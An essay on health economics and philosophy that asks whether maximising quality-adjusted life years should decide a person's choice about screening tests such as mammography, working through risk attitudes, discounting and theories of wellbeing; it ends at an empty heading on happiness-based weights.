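# Should QALY maximisation decide whether to have a medical screening test?

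## QALYs, screening tests and theories of wellbeing

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life in full health, or an equivalent longer period in worse health. Health economists use QALYs to measure the benefit of treatments, vaccines and tests because they combine length and quality of life in one number. Medical screening means testing people who have no symptoms in order to find a disease or its precursors early. Researchers and committees often judge a screening test by whether it raises the expected number of QALYs. A person invited for screening could in principle do the same, estimating her expected QALYs with and without the test and choosing the option with the higher total. This rule is called QALY maximisation. Whether it is a good rule for her depends partly on medical evidence and partly on what makes a life go well.

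A person's QALYs are the sum of the time spent in each state of health multiplied by that state's quality weight. The weight is 1 for full health, 0 for a state no better than being dead, and less than 0 for states that people judge to be worse than that. Ten years at a weight of 0.8 make 8 QALYs, and four more at 0.5 would add 2. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) defines the gain from a treatment as the difference between the total with it and the total without it. In the English figures it cites, a newborn girl could expect to live longer than a newborn boy (83.33 years against 79.67), but each could expect only about 68.2 QALYs, because the average weight over a woman's life was lower.

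When an outcome is uncertain, analysts multiply its QALYs by its probability. A one-in-1,000 chance of gaining 15 QALYs is worth 0.015 expected QALYs, or about five and a half days in full health. Screening calculations tend to involve a small chance of a large gain, as in this example.

### Where the measure and its weights come from

Cost-effectiveness analysis came to health from American military planning. According to Spencer, Rivero-Arias and colleagues in *The QALY at 50* (2022), analysts in the early 1960s compared designs for nuclear shelters by their cost per life saved, without considering the condition in which survivors would live. In 1968 the economist Herbert Klarman compared kidney transplants with dialysis and credited transplant patients with about 25% more quality-adjusted life, though he had no data for this figure. In 1970 two independent reports proposed ways of finding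 such figures by asking people. George Torrance wrote one for the government of Ontario. Sol Fanshel and James Bush wrote the other for New York State and illustrated their index with a programme that screened children for tuberculosis. The term QALY came later, and historians still dispute who first used it (MacKillop and Sheard, *Quantifying life*, 2018).

Torrance himself invented the time trade-off, in which an interviewer asks how many years of life a person would give up to spend the remaining years in full health rather than in a given health state. Zameska (2019), in *Valuing Health*, gives the example of someone who finds eight years in full health exactly as good as ten years with type 2 diabetes, and so gives diabetes a weight of 8/10, or 0.8. In the standard gamble, the person instead chooses between staying in the health state for certain and taking a treatment that will either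 restore full health or kill them. The interviewer varies the risk of death until the two options seem equally good. A person who would accept a risk of up to 20% gives the state a weight of 0.8.

The two methods often give different weights for the same state. One explanation that Turner and colleagues mention is that only the gamble reflects a person's attitude to risk, which QALY sums leave out.

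Both kinds of interview are slow, so most studies use a questionnaire. The best known, EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Patients tick a level for each, and researchers convert the answers into a quality weight using a table based on the preferences of the general public. This means that other people value the health state the patient describes, and they can misjudge it. For example, people with paraplegia often adapt to it in ways that healthy people do not foresee. Short questionnaires can also miss small changes in health, which is a particular worry for screening because a common harm is temporary anxiety.

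### How screening differs from treatment

People who accept screening feel well, unlike a patient who sees a doctor about a lump. The UK National Screening Committee, which recommends whether UK programmes should start, change or stop, says in *What evidence supports the UK NSC to recommend screening* (2026) that most of them will never develop the condition. It concludes that screening needs stronger evidence than most other healthcare. The epidemiologists Archie Cochrane and Walter Holland argued in 1971 that a doctor whom a patient asks for help is responsible only for doing the best that current knowledge allows, but a doctor who offers a test to healthy people should have "conclusive evidence" that it can change the course of the disease for a significant proportion of them. Evans, Thornton and Chalmers reprint the passage in *Testing Treatments* (2011).

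The breast screening figures below show the rough proportions. They come from the Harding Center's *Early detection of breast cancer by mammography screening* (2021), a fact box based on a 2013 review of trials, and refer mainly to women aged 50 and over.

| Outcome over about 11 years | 1,000 women without screening | 1,000 women with screening |
|---|---|---|
| Death from breast cancer | 5 | 4 |
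| Death from any cancer | 22 | 22 |
| False positive, leading to more tests or a biopsy | – | 100 |
| Overdiagnosis, leading to removal of part or all of a breast | – | 5 |

A false positive is a test result that suggests disease in someone who does not have it. In breast screening, further tests eventually clear a woman with a false positive, though she may have had weeks of worry and a needle biopsy. Overdiagnosis means finding a real disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. The World Health Organization's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) states that doctors cannot tell an overdiagnosed patient from one whose cancer would have killed her, and so must offer treatment to both. An overdiagnosed woman may well believe for the rest of her life that the test saved her.

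Other estimates are more favourable to screening, but the general picture is the same. An English leaflet reproduced by WHO gives one life saved and three overdiagnoses for every 200 women screened every three years from age 50 to 70. That is 5 lives saved and 15 overdiagnoses per 1,000 women, over a much longer period. *Five-Year Absolute Risk–Based and Age-Based Breast Cancer Screening in the US* (Alagoz, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models 1,000 American women who had a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. Screening prevented 6.8 deaths from breast cancer and added 127 years of life in total. It also produced 1,365 false positives, an average of more than one per woman over about 16 mammograms each.

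Lead time is how much earlier screening brings a diagnosis. It is not in the table because the table counts people. Suppose a woman will die of a cancer at 70 whatever anyone does. If she finds a lump at 67, she survives three years from diagnosis. If a scan finds the cancer at 63, she survives seven years from diagnosis but still dies at 70. Without better treatment, lead time can only reduce her QALYs, because she spends four otherwise ordinary years as a cancer patient.

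Japan's experience of screening for neuroblastoma, a rare childhood tumour, shows how badly survival figures can mislead. According to Evans and colleagues, Japan began screening all infants in 1985. Doctors diagnosed 337 infants in the first three years, and 97% of these were alive in 1990. But after twenty years there was no sign that fewer children were dying of the disease. The survival rate was high partly because of lead time and partly because the test mostly picked up slow-growing tumours, some of which would have disappeared without treatment. When an Australian specialist recalculated survival from birth instead of from diagnosis, the screened children no longer had an advantage. Trials in Canada and Germany, with about three million children, also found no benefit, and Japan stopped screening in 2004.

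The harms of screening also come early and its benefits late. A false positive causes harm within months, while preventing a death brings a gain only from the date the woman would otherwise have died. Groeneweg, van Ravesteyn and colleagues (2025), in *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening*, simulated Norwegian women invited to screening every two years from age 50 to 69. In a scenario based on an established microsimulation (a computer model that follows many imagined individuals through disease, testing, treatment and death), the running total of QALYs stayed below zero until the women were 61. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, it stayed below zero until they were 76. The researchers did not apply discounting, which gives later benefits less weight than earlier ones and would have made the total look worse.

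### The simplest case for QALYs

Judging breast screening by the number of deaths it prevents ignores false positives and unnecessary operations. It also counts a death postponed at age 52 the same as one postponed at 84. QALYs measure all of these effects on one scale. In a microsimulation scenario by Groeneweg and colleagues, screening gained 7,284 life-years per 100,000 women. Milder treatment of cancers caught early added 124 QALYs, while false positives subtracted 565 and overdiagnosis 24. The net gain was 6,819 QALYs, or about 25 days in full health for each woman.

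Some of the figures behind this total are open to doubt. The researchers did not allow for the poorer general health of older women, so they probably overestimated the gain. The table also shows a fall in deaths from breast cancer but not in deaths from all cancers, which is puzzling. To deal with this, the researchers assumed that 80% of the life-years implied by fewer breast cancer deaths were real.

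Still, the assumptions are stated openly, and a reader can change them. The simulation had about 14,700 false positives and treated each as equivalent to losing about 14 days in full health. A reader who thinks that is too little for a cancer scare can use a higher figure. In the American figures, screening gained 127 life-years and produced 1,365 false positives, so the scares alone would cancel the gain if each were as bad as losing roughly 34 days. Unlike a count of deaths prevented, this gives a woman a figure she can compare with how bad a false alarm would be for her.

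### What "good for a person" could mean

A QALY total is meant to measure how much good something does. The philosopher John Broome accepts in *Qalys* (1993) that the weights could be based on how people feel in each state of health, on what they prefer, or on some objective principles. These options match the main families of theory about wellbeing.

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that its experiences are pleasant rather than unpleasant. For them, a false positive is bad because of the fear and discomfort it causes, and an extra year is good only if it is pleasant on balance. Hedonism is a view only about wellbeing. Hedonistic utilitarianism adds that the right act produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain across everyone affected. People disagree about whether QALYs presuppose hedonistic utilitarianism.

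On a preference-based account, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, or would want if informed. A woman who wants to know whether she has cancer may benefit from a scan even if the knowledge makes her no happier. If only informed preferences count, a wish for screening that is based on an exaggerated idea of its benefits may carry little weight.

Objective-list theorists think certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Knowledge, friendship and achievement are the usual examples, though the lists differ. Health may itself be on the list, or may matter because of what it lets a person do.

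QALYs can be based on the time trade-off and the standard gamble without assuming a preference-based account of wellbeing. Zameska distinguishes two other reasons for asking people what they prefer. Preferences may be good evidence of wellbeing even if wellbeing consists in something else, so a hedonist could consistently use a time trade-off survey. Asking people may also be a way of showing them respect.

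### The person, the doctor and the programme

Arguments about whether a test is worthwhile often mix up three questions: what is best for this person, what a doctor should advise, and what a public programme should offer.

The best choice for a particular woman depends on her risk of the disease, her other illnesses and, on some theories of wellbeing, her wishes. Even if breast screening has good results on average, a woman with severe heart failure may not live the ten years or so it takes to benefit.

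A doctor has to consider who is entitled to decide as well as what would be best. The UK National Screening Committee's *Informed choice* says that information should present accepting and declining as "equally valid choices". A doctor who privately thinks the test would benefit a patient can follow that advice by giving her the figures without pressing her.

A screening programme has a budget and serves many people. The UK National Screening Committee's *The pros and cons of screening* says the same money might achieve more in treatment services or awareness campaigns. The UK's *Criteria for a population screening programme* says, among other conditions, that the benefit to individuals should outweigh the harms and that the programme should be value for money. A test could meet the first condition and fail the second. Treating the young tends to yield more QALYs than treating the old, so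 maximising QALYs tends to favour the young. Broome argues that this may be unfair even when the count is correct, because QALYs measure only benefit.

Health economists built the QALY mainly for decisions about programmes. *Health economics and health preference concepts to orthopedics practitioners*, an introduction for surgeons, even denies that it was designed for decisions about a single patient. Yet Broome starts with the single patient, as the simplest case. He points out that if we already knew which option she preferred, and took her preference to show what is better for her, we would not need to calculate QALYs. The calculation is useful when she is too ill or too young to say what she prefers, or when the decision concerns people whom nobody has yet identified.

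A healthy adult invited to screening fits none of those descriptions. But she may have no settled preference about whether to accept a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm for a one-in-1,000 chance of escaping death from cancer, and a calculation might help her form one. She would then be using QALYs as a procedure, meaning a method for reaching a decision. A criterion is what makes a choice the right one. Someone who accepts QALY maximisation as the criterion may never do the calculation, because following a competent committee's advice is more likely to find the option with the most QALYs than doing the sums herself. It is also possible to do the calculation carefully while believing that the right choice is the one that best fits one's informed wishes.

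Objections to QALY maximisation should therefore be divided into those against the procedure and those against the criterion. If no one can accurately estimate the chances and weights for a particular woman, that counts only against the procedure. There is an objection to the criterion itself if she understands the figures and prefers, with good reason, the option with fewer expected QALYs.

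## When adding up QALYs matches what a person prefers

Whether a woman prefers the option with the most expected QALYs depends on how she compares one period of her life with another, how much she cares about the distant future, and how she feels about gambles. Economists and philosophers have worked out which preferences match QALY maximisation.

### Broome's formula

Broome starts with lives whose course is certain. Suppose a woman has n years left, with health q₁ in the first year, q₂ in the second, and so on. Broome calls her a discounted-QALY maximiser if she always prefers the life with the higher value of

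V = v(q₁) + r₂v(q₂) + r₃v(q₃) + … + rₙv(qₙ)

Here v(q) is the quality weight for a state of health. The discount factors r₂, r₃ and so on are how much each later year counts compared with the first. If they all equal 1, V is an ordinary total of QALYs. If she discounts at 3.5% a year, her second year counts 0.97 times as much as her first, and her twentieth about 0.52 times as much.

The formula requires that a person's preferences about her health in any group of years not depend on her health in the other years, a condition called additive separability. Broome thinks this is the most doubtful condition. In an experiment described in *QALYs and HYEs* (Bleichrodt 1995), most volunteers chose three months in a very poor state over immediate death, but chose immediate death over eight years in the same state. No single quality weight can represent both choices, because a positive weight makes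 eight years better than death and a negative weight makes even three months worse than death.

There must also be a quality of life, given a weight of 0, that is always valueless. This means that the person is indifferent between living through it and not, however long she has lived and whatever her life has been like. The condition would fail for someone who thought a year under heavy sedation was neither good nor bad after a life of illness, but was a bad ending to a healthy life.

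Broome derives the formula by adapting a proof from decision theory. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if she multiplied the value of each outcome by its probability and added up the results. Broome replaces Savage's possible states of the world with times in a life, and the outcome in each state with the person's health at each time. The discount factors take the place of probabilities. Separability corresponds to Savage's rule that a person choosing between two gambles can ignore any event in which both have the same result. The proof covers only lives of equal length, so Broome extends shorter ones with time in the valueless state, which by definition makes no difference to the person.

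Discounting also affects how researchers should interpret a time trade-off. A woman who discounts at 3.5% a year, and whose true weight for some illness is 0.5, will say that about 4.6 healthy years are as good as ten years with the illness. She gives up more than five years because they come at the end, when years count least for her. An interviewer who ignores discounting will record a weight of 0.46.

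### Adding risk

A person deciding whether to have a screening test does not know how long or how healthily she will live, so most of the theory assumes expected utility. This means that each outcome can be given a number, called a utility, so that she always prefers the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Utilities only have to fit her choices, so they need not equal QALYs.

Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980), in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, looked for a utility function that could help patients with heart or kidney disease choose between treatments. Their analysis gives the standard conditions for a person's utility to equal her QALYs:

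- Her preferences between gambles on length of life do not depend on her state of health, and her preferences between gambles on health do not depend on how long she will live.
- She would give up the same proportion of her remaining life for a cure however long she had left. If she would give up one year out of ten, she would give up two out of twenty.
- She is risk neutral about life-years, so an equal chance of 5 or 15 years is exactly as good for her as 10 years for certain.

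Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, gave a much shorter derivation. They require risk neutrality in every state of health, plus the zero-condition, which is that a person's state of health makes no difference if she has no time left to live. We can plot utility against years lived for each state of health. If she is risk neutral, each graph is a straight line. By the zero-condition, all the lines start from the same point, which can be set at zero. The utility of a number of years in a state is then that number multiplied by the slope of the line, which is the quality weight.

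Hardly anyone would dispute the zero-condition, so for constant states of health the dispute is about risk neutrality. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that a critic who accepts risk neutrality must also accept the other conditions on the list, because they follow from it. But they conclude that QALYs are at best an approximation, because studies generally find that people are not risk neutral about life-years.

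Both proofs cover only people whose health stays the same until they die. Broome makes this complaint about Pliskin and colleagues, and it matters for screening, which typically leads to a sequence such as good health, a worrying result, an operation and good health again. To cover sequences, analysts have to assume separability as well, and for gambles this is a stronger assumption than it sounds. Bleichrodt illustrates it with a pair of treatments like these:

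- Treatment A gives an equal chance of two good years or two bad ones.
- Treatment B gives one good year and one bad year, with an equal chance of either order.

Each treatment gives a 50% chance of good health in each year. If the years are separable even in gambles, the person must be indifferent between the two treatments. Bleichrodt expects most people to prefer B, which rules out the worst result. They could prefer B even if their preferences satisfy separability whenever the outcome is certain, as the next example shows.

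### Amanda's two weights

Broome's imaginary patient Amanda does not discount future years. She is indifferent between ten years in a poor state of health and five years in full health, so her weight for the state is 0.5. But she dislikes gambles. She is also indifferent between the same ten years and a treatment with a 0.71 chance of ten healthy years and a 0.29 chance of immediate death. A researcher using the standard gamble would record a weight of 0.71.

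Amanda's answers are consistent, since they fit a person whose utility is the square root of her total QALYs. Ten years in the poor state give 5 QALYs, which have a utility of about 2.24. Ten healthy years have a utility of about 3.16, so a 0.71 chance of them has an expected utility of about 2.24 too.

Broome thinks 0.71 is the wrong weight. It would count ten years in the poor state as 7.1 QALYs, although Amanda considers them no better than five healthy years. Broome concludes that there is little reason to trust the standard gamble, since it gives the right weight only for people who are risk neutral about QALYs.

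The 0.71 figure does work in a different formula. Miyamoto (1999), in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years (QALY) Utility Models*, describes a family of models, first proposed by Pliskin and colleagues, in which utility is a health weight multiplied by the number of years raised to some power. For Amanda the power is one half. The square root of ten years is 3.16, and multiplying it by 0.71 gives the correct utility of 2.24. The mistake is to multiply a weight from a gamble by the plain number of years. According to Miyamoto, applied studies almost always use the plain number.

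Amanda's choices alone cannot settle which of her numbers measures how good her life would be for her, because they fit two explanations. Some economists hold that a rational person always chooses the gamble with the greatest expected good, a view Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. If it is true, ten years in the poor state are 0.71 times as good for Amanda as ten healthy years. Broome finds it more plausible that they are half as good, and that she asks for better odds because she is cautious about her own good.

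### Two screening decisions

Suppose that without screening a woman has a 99% chance of 20 QALYs and a 1% chance of dying early from a cancer, with 4 QALYs. If she is screened, she is certain to avoid the early death and to lose 0.17 QALYs, equivalent to about 62 days in full health, from the test and its aftermath. Her expected total is 19.84 QALYs without screening and 19.83 with it, so a QALY maximiser would decline the test.

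Someone like Amanda accepts screening, because her expected utility is 4.453 with it and 4.447 without it. She would give up as much as 0.22 QALYs to be screened, or about 80 days in full health, while a QALY maximiser would give up at most 58 days. People do roughly the same thing when they pay more to insure a house than the average loss.

A difference of this size matters only when the benefits and harms of a test are nearly equal. In Groeneweg and colleagues' Norwegian simulation of breast screening, the gains were more than ten times the losses from false positives and overdiagnosis. A cautious woman who accepted those figures would have even more reason to attend than a QALY maximiser.

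A cautious person can also have reason to decline screening. Suppose the test itself did no harm, but treatment prompted by it immediately killed 0.8% of the women who took part. This figure is unrealistically high, and is chosen to make the expected total 19.84 QALYs with or without screening. A QALY maximiser would be indifferent, but Amanda would decline, because her expected utility would be 4.436 with screening and 4.447 without it.

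Whether a test is worth having can also depend on when the gain comes. Another woman can have a test that would make her lose 0.05 QALYs this year, equivalent to about 18 days in full health, for an expected gain of 0.08 QALYs in 20 years' time. If she does not discount future health, she should have the test. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, the gain is worth 0.08/1.035²⁰, or about 0.040 QALYs today. This is less than the 0.05 she would lose, so she should decline. She should accept if her discount rate is below about 2.4%, or if it is 3.5% but the gain would come within 13 years.

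Many people care less about their distant future, and whether this is a mistake about their own good is a separate question. If the only aim is to predict what a woman prefers, the right discount rate is her own, because a standard rate from a guideline may give the wrong answer for her.

Discounting and caution can also cancel out. The table shows the first example with both applied, assuming that all the QALYs are years in full health and that the loss from screening comes at once. Figures are comparable only within a row.

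| What the woman maximises | Without screening | With screening | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected QALYs | 19.84 | 19.83 | Decline |
| Expected square root of QALYs | 4.447 | 4.453 | Accept |
| Expected QALYs, discounted at 3.5% | 14.60 | 14.54 | Decline |
| Expected square root of discounted QALYs | 3.816 | 3.813 | Decline |

The woman in the bottom row violates two of the conditions for QALY maximisation and still makes the same choice as a QALY maximiser. Evidence that people discount the future or dislike risk therefore does not by itself prove that QALY maximisation would give them the wrong choice about a particular test. That depends on the size and direction of each effect.

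The two effects are connected. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that someone who is risk neutral about discounted years will look cautious to a researcher who counts undiscounted years. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, ten years for certain are worth 8.6 discounted years, while an equal chance of 20 years or immediate death is worth only 7.4, so she will choose the ten years even if she does not dislike gambling.

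### Valuing whole lives instead of years

If the value of a year depends on the years around it, one remedy is to value a person's whole future together. In *Quality-adjusted Life Years, Utility Theory, and Healthy-years Equivalents*, Mehrez and Gafni (1989) argued that QALYs only partly reflect a person's preferences and can lead to choosing a treatment she does not want. They proposed asking her how many years in full health would be as good as an entire future, with all its changes in health, and called the answer a healthy-years equivalent.

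Wakker (1996), in *A Criticism of Healthy-years Equivalents*, gives the example of a patient who will be hoarse for five years, then mute for five years, and then die. If she finds this as good as 9.5 healthy years, its healthy-years equivalent is 9.5, and nobody needs to weight hoarseness and muteness separately. For screening, healthy-years equivalents could allow for a cancer diagnosis that changes how a woman feels about the rest of her life, or a second false alarm that is much worse than the first.

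Bleichrodt concludes that the method is theoretically sounder. It does not require separability, equal importance for every stage of life, or preferences that stay the same as people age. It still assumes that health can be valued separately from everything else, such as wealth.

The drawback of valuing whole sequences of health states is the number of questions people must answer. With four states of health and 20 years to live, there are about a trillion possible year-by-year sequences, while a QALY calculation needs only four weights. An analyst would need values only for the sequences that come up in the decision, but a microsimulation can produce thousands. Bleichrodt calls the task "time-consuming and complicated" and suggests a compromise in which the values of the years are multiplied together instead of added. This allows some interaction between years and needs only one more type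 of question, in which people say what chance of lifelong full health, with immediate death as the alternative, would be as good as one healthy year for certain.

In *The Healthy-years Equivalents* (1991), Mehrez and Gafni also proposed an elaborate way of asking patients how many healthy years their future is worth, using two gambles. The hoarse patient might first say that her future is as good as a 97% chance of ten healthy years and a 3% chance of death, and then that this gamble is as good as 9.5 healthy years for certain. Wakker objects that she could have given the 9.5 directly, as in a time trade-off. Mehrez and Gafni replied that the two methods could disagree, and gave the example of a patient who rates the same 15 years in poor health as equal to 8 healthy years by one method and 11 by the other. Wakker points out that such a patient contradicts herself, since 8 healthy years cannot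 be as good as 11.

Wakker's more important point for screening is that healthy-years equivalents leave out attitudes to risk. The gamble in the middle of the procedure cancels out, so a bold person and a cautious one will give the same answers if they agree about outcomes that are certain. If the outcomes in the first screening example were already years in full health, averaging their healthy-years equivalents would again give 19.84 and 19.83, and would wrongly predict that Amanda declines. One could instead ask her for the healthy-years equivalent of each whole gamble, but then she would have to work out how she feels about screening before the method could help her.

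Wakker does recommend healthy-years equivalents for talking to patients, who can understand "9.5 healthy years" more easily than a utility of 0.97. Theoretical work also still uses the idea. *Integrating equity and productivity in health evaluation* (2026) extends it to the number of healthy and fully productive years that would be as good as a given life.

### Is it reasonable to be cautious about QALYs?

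Amanda's preference for screening is a good objection to QALY maximisation only if her caution is reasonable. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma describes a choice between a treatment that is certain to shorten life by two years and one with a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years. The second treatment reduces life by 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral patient would choose it. Thoma thinks avoiding it also seems rational, even for someone who values every year equally. Screening decisions often involve this kind of choice, between a small likely loss and a small chance of a very large one.

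The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory of such choices that departs from expected utility. In *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial* (2016), she argues that a rational person needs to settle how good and how likely the outcomes are, and also how much weight to give to the better and worse ones. A cautious person might give the best half of the possibilities a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

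In the screening example, a woman without screening is sure of at least 4 QALYs and has a 99% chance of 16 more. If she gives that chance a weight of 0.98, she values going unscreened at 4 + 0.98 × 16, or 19.68 QALYs. Screening is worth 19.83, so she accepts it. She can make this choice even if she values every QALY equally and knows the probabilities exactly.

Buchak writes about early trials of HIV cures, in which volunteers face large risks for a small chance of benefit. Researchers might turn them away because the trial is bad for them on average. Buchak argues that whether a gamble is in a person's interests depends on her attitude to risk, so a bold volunteer may be right to join. If so, a cautious woman who accepts screening is also doing what is best for her, and an adviser can't show otherwise by citing her expected QALYs.

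One objection is that averages become nearly certain in large groups. If 100,000 women like the one in the example were screened, they would lose 17,000 QALYs from the test and gain about 16,000 from preventing early deaths, so they would be worse off in total, though each might have wanted the test. Buchak answers the same objection about trials by saying that nobody lives the average life, and what matters is how each person fares. This seems right as a reply to someone advising one woman, but it is less convincing as a reply to a health service that could have spent the same money on something that produced more QALYs in total.

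Buchak also concedes that a person who takes the same gamble many times will end up close to the average outcome, which makes unusual attitudes to risk harder to defend. A woman who worries about one false alarm might therefore do well to consider all the tests in her lifetime together. This argument is weaker if she fears an early death, because she cannot make up for that with better luck later.

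### Should doctors adopt the patient's attitude to risk?

Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, argues that doctors should defer to their patients' attitudes to risk. Most doctors already accept that a patient's own values determine how bad an outcome would be for her, and Makins extends the usual reasons for this to risk. If doctors defer to a patient out of respect for her autonomy, they should try to choose as she would, and her attitude to risk is part of how she chooses. If they defer because getting what she prefers is good for her, or because her preferences are evidence of what is good for her, then her preferences about risky options should count too.

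But some people dislike their own attitude to risk. Makins imagines a patient who always plays safe and wishes she were braver, because she keeps missing out on benefits. A doctor who copied her caution would be choosing badly by the patient's own standards. Makins therefore says doctors should follow the attitude to risk that the patient endorses on reflection. This is a sensible ideal, but that attitude would be hard to discover in a short appointment.

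Others doubt the principle. *What about the reasonableness of patients' risk attitudes* (2023) raises the question of whether a patient's attitude must be reasonable before a doctor defers to it. *Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms* (2023) points out that British doctors must already share decisions with patients and obtain their consent. That covers most screening, where the woman makes the choice herself. She needs information from her doctor that lets her apply her own attitude. Telling her that screening reduces QALYs by 0.01 on average would not be enough, because the average leaves out the 1% chance of an early death that a cautious woman cares about most.

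Cases are harder when someone else has to choose for the patient. Thoma argues that much then depends on what an attitude to risk is. Suppose a doctor takes the gamble for a patient who would have refused it, and the patient is lucky and loses no years. The doctor served her aims perfectly well if she cared only about how long she lived, but deprived her of something she valued if she also cared about not being exposed to the danger. Buchak's theory treats attitudes to risk as ways of pursuing one's aims, and Thoma thinks this makes the case for deferring to those attitudes less clear.

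When nobody knows the patient's attitude to risk, Buchak has proposed choosing as the most cautious reasonable person would, arguing that no reasonable patient could complain of too much caution. Buchak (2026) is still developing the principle, and now links it to the fair distribution of benefits and burdens between people. Thoma thinks Buchak hasn't explained why caution and boldness should be treated differently. The first screening example gives a reason to share that doubt. If the doctor followed the cautious rule, a risk-neutral woman would lose the equivalent of 62 healthy days for a benefit she values at 58, and she could reasonably complain of too much caution.

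## Whether QALYs presuppose hedonistic utilitarianism

People who object that QALYs presuppose hedonistic utilitarianism may have several different things in mind, because the doctrine combines four claims:

- Wellbeing consists of pleasant experience.
- The value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments.
- Different people's wellbeing can be added together.
- The right act is the one that produces the greatest total.

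A woman who works out her own expected QALYs with and without a mammogram needs to accept only the second claim and a narrow version of the fourth. She does not add anyone else's wellbeing to hers, and a strict utilitarian might criticise her for leaving out her husband's worry while she waits for the result. The quality weights she looks up are averages of many people's answers, but she uses them only to estimate her own. She needs to believe that more QALYs are better for her, but not that she has a moral duty to produce as many as possible.

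Classical utilitarianism also differs from QALY calculations in counting people who do not exist yet. If cervical screening saves a woman of 28 who later has two children, classical utilitarians count the children's happiness as a benefit of the test. Broome notes that QALY calculations traditionally leave such benefits out, and that he has never seen anyone recommend the classical method for medical decisions. But he suspects that the traditional practice has no sound justification either.

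### Adding up the good in a life

The claim about moments is harder to avoid. Broome's formula describes what a person prefers. To show that QALYs measure how good her life is for her, he adds two ethical assumptions:

- The goodness of a life is the total of the good it brings her at each time.
- How good her life is at a particular time depends only on its quality at that time. For QALYs this means her state of health, with things like wealth held constant.

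If both assumptions are true, the goodness of a life is its length adjusted for quality. Neither assumption is about pleasure, so someone who thinks a good year is one spent on friendship and useful work can add up good years just as a hedonist can.

Broome offers the assumptions only as a first approximation. An even life might be better or worse than one with ups and downs and the same total. The same state of health might be better at one age than at another, or in a long life than in a short one. He suggests being active may matter more in a short life, and freedom from pain more in a long one. If so, the right weight for the after-effects of a cancer operation depends on whether the operation succeeds.

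He is firmer about one part of the first assumption, that good counts equally at every time of life. So if a woman declines a test only because she discounts its later benefits, as in the earlier example, Broome would say the test is still better for her. Philosophers disagree about whether discounting is irrational, but he thinks that, irrational or not, it leads people to prefer less good for themselves. Someone with a preference-based account could reply that what is good for her depends on what she cares about, including how much she cares about being 70.

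### What the weights can stand for

Broome got the idea that quality weights need not rest on preferences from the economist Anthony Culyer, who helped develop it into extra-welfarism. Welfarist economists judge a situation only by people's utility, which usually means how far they get what they prefer. Brouwer, Culyer and colleagues point out in *Welfarism vs. extra-welfarism* (2008) that even this does not assume hedonism, because people can prefer things for reasons other than pleasure. Extra-welfarists also count other outcomes, such as health itself, and allow people other than those affected to decide how much each outcome matters. On their view, a QALY measures health, which policymakers value for its own sake and not just for the utility it produces.

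This means QALYs don't presuppose hedonism, but it also makes them less useful to a woman deciding for herself. Unlike a health service, she has aims other than producing health, so if QALYs measure only her health, she may sensibly accept a little less of it in return for something else she values.

MacKay, in *Calculating QALYs*, suggests another way to justify preference surveys without claiming that wellbeing consists in getting what you prefer. A survey can work like a vote, in which hedonists can answer according to how they think a health state would feel, and a keen footballer can give a very low value to losing a foot. The average then gives equal weight to everyone's idea of a good life. This is attractive for a government that should not take sides between such ideas, but less so for an individual, who has no obvious reason to run her life by a compromise between other people's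 views.

### Why a hedonist might reject the usual weights

Most quality weights come from stated preferences. *Valuing Health: A Brief Report on Subjective Well-Being versus Preferences* (Dolan and Metcalfe, 2012) quotes advice from NICE, the body that judges which treatments are good value for the English health service. NICE recommended weights based on "public preferences", with EQ-5D as the preferred questionnaire for adults. Zameska accordingly describes the background of QALYs as a form of utilitarianism that counts preferences. The critics' charge that QALYs are hedonistic is therefore nearly the opposite of the truth, since a hedonist has good reason to reject the weights in common use.

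In *QALYs versus Experience*, a lecture to health economists, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2008) distinguishes decision utility, how much people want something, from experienced utility, how good or bad it feels at the time. The time trade-off and the standard gamble measure decision utility. The public generally fears illness more than patients suffer from it. He thinks that when healthy people imagine being blind, their answers mainly reflect how much the idea frightens them.

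His best example is a study in which Smith and colleagues compared healthy people, patients with a colostomy, and former patients whose colostomy surgeons had reversed. A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, and some patients need one after surgery for bowel cancer. The three groups reported almost the same mood. But the former patients remembered their time with the bag as dreadful, and in time trade-offs they put the loss of quality of life at twice what current patients did.

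Kahneman explains this by attention. A colostomy or a paralysed leg affects a person's mood mainly while she is thinking about it, and most of the time she is thinking about something else. But a time trade-off interview makes her think about it, so even patients exaggerate its importance. People do adapt poorly to chronic pain, depression and loud noise, because these keep drawing their attention. *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health* (Dolan and Kahneman, 2008) concludes that economists should look to experienced utility instead.

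The arithmetic of QALYs would be the same if they were based on feelings instead of preferences. Kahneman notes that if one pain is twice as intense as another, five minutes of it are as bad as ten minutes of the other. QALYs weigh the severity of poor health against its duration in the same way.

But people do not remember pain this way, as a study of colonoscopy found. In this test, which some countries use to screen for bowel cancer, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel. Patients rated their pain every minute. One man's test lasted 8 minutes and another's lasted 22. The second man had more pain by any reasonable count, but the first remembered his test as worse because it ended while the pain was severe. Patients' memories depended mostly on the worst moment and the last one, and hardly at all on how long the test took.

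In a related experiment, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds in one trial. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial to repeat, up to 80% chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more.

A hedonist who adds up the pleasure and pain of each moment must call this a mistake, as Kahneman once did. He later decided that how people feel and what they think about their lives both matter, and that no single number can represent the two, which correlate only loosely, at about 0.4. The difference matters in practice for colonoscopy, because a doctor who ended the test with a few extra minutes of mild discomfort would increase the total pain but might make patients more willing to come back.

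### Weights based on happiness

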